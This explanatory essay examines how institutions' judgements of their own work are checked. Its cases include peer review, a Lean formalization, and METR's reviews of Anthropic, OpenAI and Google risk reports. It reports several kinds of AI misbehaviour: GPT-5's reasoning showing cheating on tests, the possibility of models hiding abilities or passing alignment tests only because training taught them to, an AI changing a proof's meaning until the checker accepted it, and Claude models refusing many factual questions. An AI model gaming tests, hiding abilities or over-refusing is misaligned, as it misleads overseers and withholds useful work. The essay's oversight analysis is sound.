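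From 2011, AstraZeneca's reviewers asked five things about each project: whether it had the right biological target, whether the drug would reach the right tissue, whether it was safe enough, whether the trials would enrol the right patients, and whether the drug could sell. The company also stopped rewarding teams for volume and encouraged them to look for reasons to end a project early. In 2018 Morgan and colleagues, most of them AstraZeneca employees, reported that the success rate for 2012 to 2016 had risen to 19%, compared with an industry average of about 6%.

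AstraZeneca chose and paid the reviewers, gave them full access to the data, and decided what to publish. The arrangement resembles an ordinary internal meeting on four of the five questions about independence. But the reviewers could get a project stopped, and project teams had less reason than before to resist.

The before-and-after comparison has no control group. AstraZeneca also dropped some areas of research, and it made the changes after an unusually bad period, when some recovery was likely anyway. A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more drugs. A company that starts 100 projects with a 4% success rate gets four drugs, and one that starts 21 with a 19% rate also gets about four, though it spends far less on failures. AstraZeneca apparently became better at choosing projects, but judging whether its teams became better calibrated would require their probability forecasts.

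### How many errors journal reviewers find

Most published research gets a much lighter review. A journal's editor chooses two or three experts, who are usually unpaid, often see the manuscript but not the data, and seldom publish their comments. The editor can ignore their advice, and the researchers can take a rejected paper to another journal.

Editors at medical journals have run planted-error tests of this process by adding known mistakes to a manuscript and sending it to their reviewers.

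| Experiment | Reviewers | Serious errors planted in each paper | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 607 | 9 | 2.6 in the first paper |

In an experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their comments, but neither change helped them find more errors. Schroter and colleagues trained some reviewers, which helped only slightly.

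If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors, independently of one another, they would find about 64% between them. The true figure will be lower, because some errors are harder to notice than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

Counting the errors reviewers catch makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may stop looking and recommend rejection. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 117 reviewers recommended rejection and only 15 recommended acceptance. Even so, a paper that has passed peer review may contain serious errors that all its reviewers missed. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point about WASH-1400, writing that peer review shows only that work meets the normal standards of its field.

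### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Someone first rewrites the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then verifies that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is one of the hardest to check by reading. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In the early 1980s, leaders of the project announced that the proof was complete, but one part was unfinished. Two mathematicians completed that part in 2004, in more than 1,000 pages.

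On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

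The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the 1986 proof relied on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

Mathematicians were right to trust the classification, but the written proof deserved less confidence than the result. The proof had about one noteworthy problem per 440 pages, and one false claim had survived for forty years in a heavily studied area. None of the problems changed the final list of groups. This is some evidence that experts can judge well whether a theorem is true even when they miss errors in its proof. But this is only one famous theorem, which many people had examined and used, so obscure results may be less reliable.

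Axiom published the code, so anyone with a large enough computer can rerun its check, and a critic will get the same result from the kernel as the company did. This makes the check's independence much less important than usual, though it looks poor by the usual standards because Axiom wrote the proof, paid for the work and ran the check.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

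Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November the post's writer had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The writer thought the proof itself was the strongest evidence that the definitions were right, presumably because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the list false and impossible to prove. Lean's kernel has also had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so it is useful to check a proof with a second, separately written program.

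A correct Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying article is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until the kernel accepts the result. The paper identifies such differences between OpenAI's written and formal proofs about the equations of fluid flow. The formal proof establishes its own theorem, but a person still needs to check the article before others learn the argument from it or reuse its steps.

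## How AI companies' judgements of their own systems have been checked

An AI company's claim that its models pose little danger or speed up its research is much harder to check than a Lean proof, because outsiders need evidence that the company controls and often nobody learns the right answer. The clearest test so far concerned a simpler belief about whether AI tools were saving programmers time.

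### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had been contributing to large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced open-source programmers expected AI to reduce the time a job took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but jobs had taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

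Doing the work did not correct the programmers' misjudgement because they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The difference appeared only when METR compared many randomly assigned jobs.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long replaced, and they worked on code they already knew very well. The trial is still useful evidence about self-assessment because it compared people's beliefs about their own work with a measured result.

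METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published the following February, suggested that AI sped up the work but were very uncertain. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Selection bias made even these figures from METR hard to interpret, and the problem grew as programmers became more convinced that AI helped them. Some programmers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The tasks that AI would have helped with most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the true time saving was probably larger than the measured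 one.

A survey avoids this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But a survey records only what people believe. Surveying 349 programmers like the 16 in the 2025 trial would only have measured their mistaken belief more precisely.

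### METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports, which METR has reviewed repeatedly, also used staff opinion as part of their evidence. The first review, in October 2025, covered the pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. Anthropic argued that its assessment would also hold for future models within certain limits, so the assessment was partly a forecast.

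METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion and thought the review came much closer than earlier ones to the scrutiny it wanted. But it warned that its methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review. METR's agreement therefore counted for more if one already trusted Anthropic to supply honest and complete evidence.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had published the report on 11 February and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed each version separately, listed the differences, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. Because both reviews were published, readers can see what METR thought of the original report, and so how well Anthropic had judged the risk without help.

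METR was much more critical in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which followed in May. In that section of its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR did not think the evidence adequately supported this.

Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It added that it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no".

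The miscount would have made little difference to the statistics. If sixteen randomly chosen staff all answered "no", the share of all staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as 17%, using the usual 95% limit. With fifteen answers, the limit is 18%. The small sample and the difficulty of the question matter far more than the blank. But the mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion, which may be why the company did not catch it.

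METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. But by May, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. The lack of reports is meaningful evidence because many people had used the model since February and would have had good reason to announce a success. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk but more confident than its published evidence justified.

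METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other measures that might give earlier warning. It again wrote a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic's next report, in August, estimated the speed-up. This is the clearest sign in the series that a review may have changed what Anthropic measured, but the link is uncertain because earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy had already mentioned dramatic acceleration.

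### Low, very low and somewhat unlikely

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the estimate went from "very low" to "low", and that Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The company corrected itself after things had gone wrong, as NASA did after its accidents, though in this case there had been no catastrophe.

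Nobody can say how large the correction was, because neither term is a number. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses such terms throughout. One of its main claims is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

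Whether four such findings justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each figure is what a person who started at 50% would conclude from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that tests would expose a misaligned model, the probability could stay near 15%. A reviewer therefore has to examine the links between the arguments as well as each argument separately.

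METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who wrote it, call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. A week later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), under a heading about METR questioning the report's methodology.

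In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

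Anthropic did put a number on one of its claims in August. Its safety policy contains a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, meaning a level defined in advance at which the company has promised to act. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

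1. It observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR checked Anthropic's position in two documents published on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took about as much staff time as two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

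The main published measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and then. It could now set this beside the public report and the private one, which Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares:

| Source | How much faster than before |
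|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2, more likely too high than too low, but possibly above 2 |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's analysis of test scores, November | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

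Anthropic's public and private estimates are nearly the same size, but the public version left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the threshold was exactly two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the uncertainty in its own figure of 1.9 follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. On that evidence, "not yet" was overprecise, and it would have been fair to say "probably not yet".

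The gap between Anthropic's internal and published estimates is weak evidence of strategic misrepresentation, although the company had a motive to stay below a threshold that required it to act. The private report leaned toward the same conclusion as the public one, and a writer shortening a long argument can lose a qualification without meaning to mislead.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

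METR's own figure is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable assumptions about the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Many of the tests were also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

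METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably contributed a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would have sped it up by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold could therefore depend on whether the threshold's factor of two refers to all the acceleration or only to the part that AI caused. Cotra takes it to refer to all the acceleration, and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

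In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the threshold covers both observation and expectation, Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting that the August report was wrong.

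Of all the reviews in the series, this one preceded the clearest change in Anthropic's stated position. It is hard to say how much of the change METR caused. Anthropic had seen METR's findings before publication to decide what to redact, but it had also acquired stronger models since July. Companies also have a separate reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue over misleading filings. The new position is closer to METR's estimate, but nobody can tell whether it is more accurate, because there is no independent record of the true rate to check either against.

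The assessment also seems to have changed the reviewers' minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's conclusion is therefore more informative than Team B's, which its members had largely expected. METR's surprise puzzled Mowshowitz, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier and people inside the companies had long been saying that progress was speeding up.

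### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls in October, saying that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff voted by adding emoji to a message, so they could see their colleagues' answers, and those most enthusiastic about the model may have been the most likely to vote.

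The two figures can both be right, because they measure different things. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up that researchers would need:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let c be the old rate of improvement from computing power and s the old rate from better methods. Methods must then improve faster by a factor of 2 + c/s. That is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if computing power contributed half as much as methods.
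2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling it takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staying at the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess for the total is about 10 times.

Her answer is close to the staff's 12, but it rests on simple assumptions that nobody has tested at Anthropic. For example, if labour matters less than experiments, researchers would need to work much more than 10 times as fast to double overall progress.

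The 2025 trial gives a reason to expect the staff's answer to be too high. The programmers in that trial thought AI let them work 1.25 times as fast, when it had slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If the staff made the same error, the true figure would be 8 times rather than 12. There is no reason to expect the same error with much better tools, but even 8 would be compatible with Cotra's rough calculation.

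A company's staff can overrate how much AI helps them while its public report understates how much AI helps the company. Each person notices the hours saved on a piece of code, but few see how long the finished experiment then waits for computing power, or whether it leads to a better model. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR they were trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

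### What METR may see and publish

METR was able to do much more in some of these reviews than in others. Its terms varied widely even within 2026:

| Assessment | What METR could see | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Risks inside four AI companies, May | Internal models, their written reasoning, and unpublished evidence | Which unpublished evidence METR could disclose |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |
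| Misalignment section of the August report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither |
| Acceleration of research, November | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public |

METR (2026) did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement and took no payment for the November assessment either. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for analysing data. METR says other companies have also given it such access. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access it cannot get elsewhere. It acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

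Jurkovic and colleagues say that they did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks in October, although they improved the wording and part of their method in response to its comments. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers know that the company may block a draft it dislikes. Readers who see only the published reviews also cannot tell whether a company has blocked others.

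Redaction was a larger problem in November. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of what might slow progress down, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

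The reason is plausible, since details of how one company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals and could accelerate the whole field. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, and METR said they had to do so more than is ideal. METR secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something important, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. The pilot study of four companies had gone better. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

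A company can also limit a review by narrowing what it covers. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Without such a check, outsiders cannot verify promises about that split, such as OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team.

METR also conducted most of these reviews. It and the AI companies recruit from the same small community, and one member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. If METR shares a blind spot with the insiders, every company that relies on METR will have the same gap in its checks.

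Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with others. More reviewers could reduce the dependence on METR, but Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner, and Anthropic chooses all of the reviewers.

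These changes help most with the third of the five questions about independence, what reviewers may see. They don't change the answer to the last, whether anyone must act on the findings. METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but it cannot delay a model or make the company correct a report.

### Checks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has allowed similar reviews of individual models. Before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model and asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters outsiders could not test. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR writes that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. An AI system also read GPT-5's written reasoning, found many cases of cheating on tests, and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be hiding its abilities. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to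 approve METR's published account. METR later evaluated at least two more of the company's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

The checklist deals with a problem that every outside tester faces. If METR finds that a model cannot do something dangerous, the reason may be that the company supplied a weaker version or trained the model on similar tests. A company could lie when asked about this directly, but a false written answer would harm the company more than silence if it were discovered.

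In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, each using the tests it had developed for its own. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, refusing as many as 70% of questions in some tests. This reduced false statements but made the models less useful.

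Rival AI companies have the skill to find each other's faults and are unlikely to be lenient to earn a fee, but they can also retaliate, which may keep criticism polite. The exchange in which two companies tested each other's models did not examine either company's estimate of its own risks, so it could not show whether those estimates were overconfident. The companies also did not publish predictions of what the other would find. If each had first forecast how its own models would do on the other's tests, the results would have shown how accurate both companies' forecasts were.

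In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Critics can challenge the specific claims in a safety case, much as they can with the numbered claims Anthropic made in August. A safety case will test the company's confidence only if someone outside the team can see the evidence and has a real chance of stopping the model.

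Google has published less about outside reviews of its own risk estimates. It took part in METR's pilot study, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that several outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. These tests could find dangerous behaviour, but they did not produce a public outside review of Google's reasoning like the one METR wrote of Anthropic's in May.

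The companies also set different thresholds for AI that accelerates research, which makes their statements hard to compare. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI set its highest level at either a superhuman AI researcher or a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. Google's policy that year referred to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. A company moving at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic would be around Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, but it could argue that it had or had not reached Google's. An outside reviewer therefore has a figure to check only for Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds.

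### What the law requires

European law goes furthest toward making outside evaluation compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models and to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, but it does not itself require outsiders to do the testing. That requirement appears in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused.

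Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators examine such a model, with two main exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could matter because few organisations have the necessary skills. Companies must explain to the EU's AI Office why they used an exception and send it any reports from outside evaluators. The office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. METR gives the office technical help while also depending on the companies for access.

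California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the Act doesn't require them to involve any.

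The Californian law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Prosecutors can therefore use it to punish strategic misrepresentation if they can prove it, but it does not cover most sincere overconfidence. Neither set of rules requires companies to state their risk estimates as probabilities, so a regulator with ten years of these reports still could not calculate how well calibrated the companies had been.
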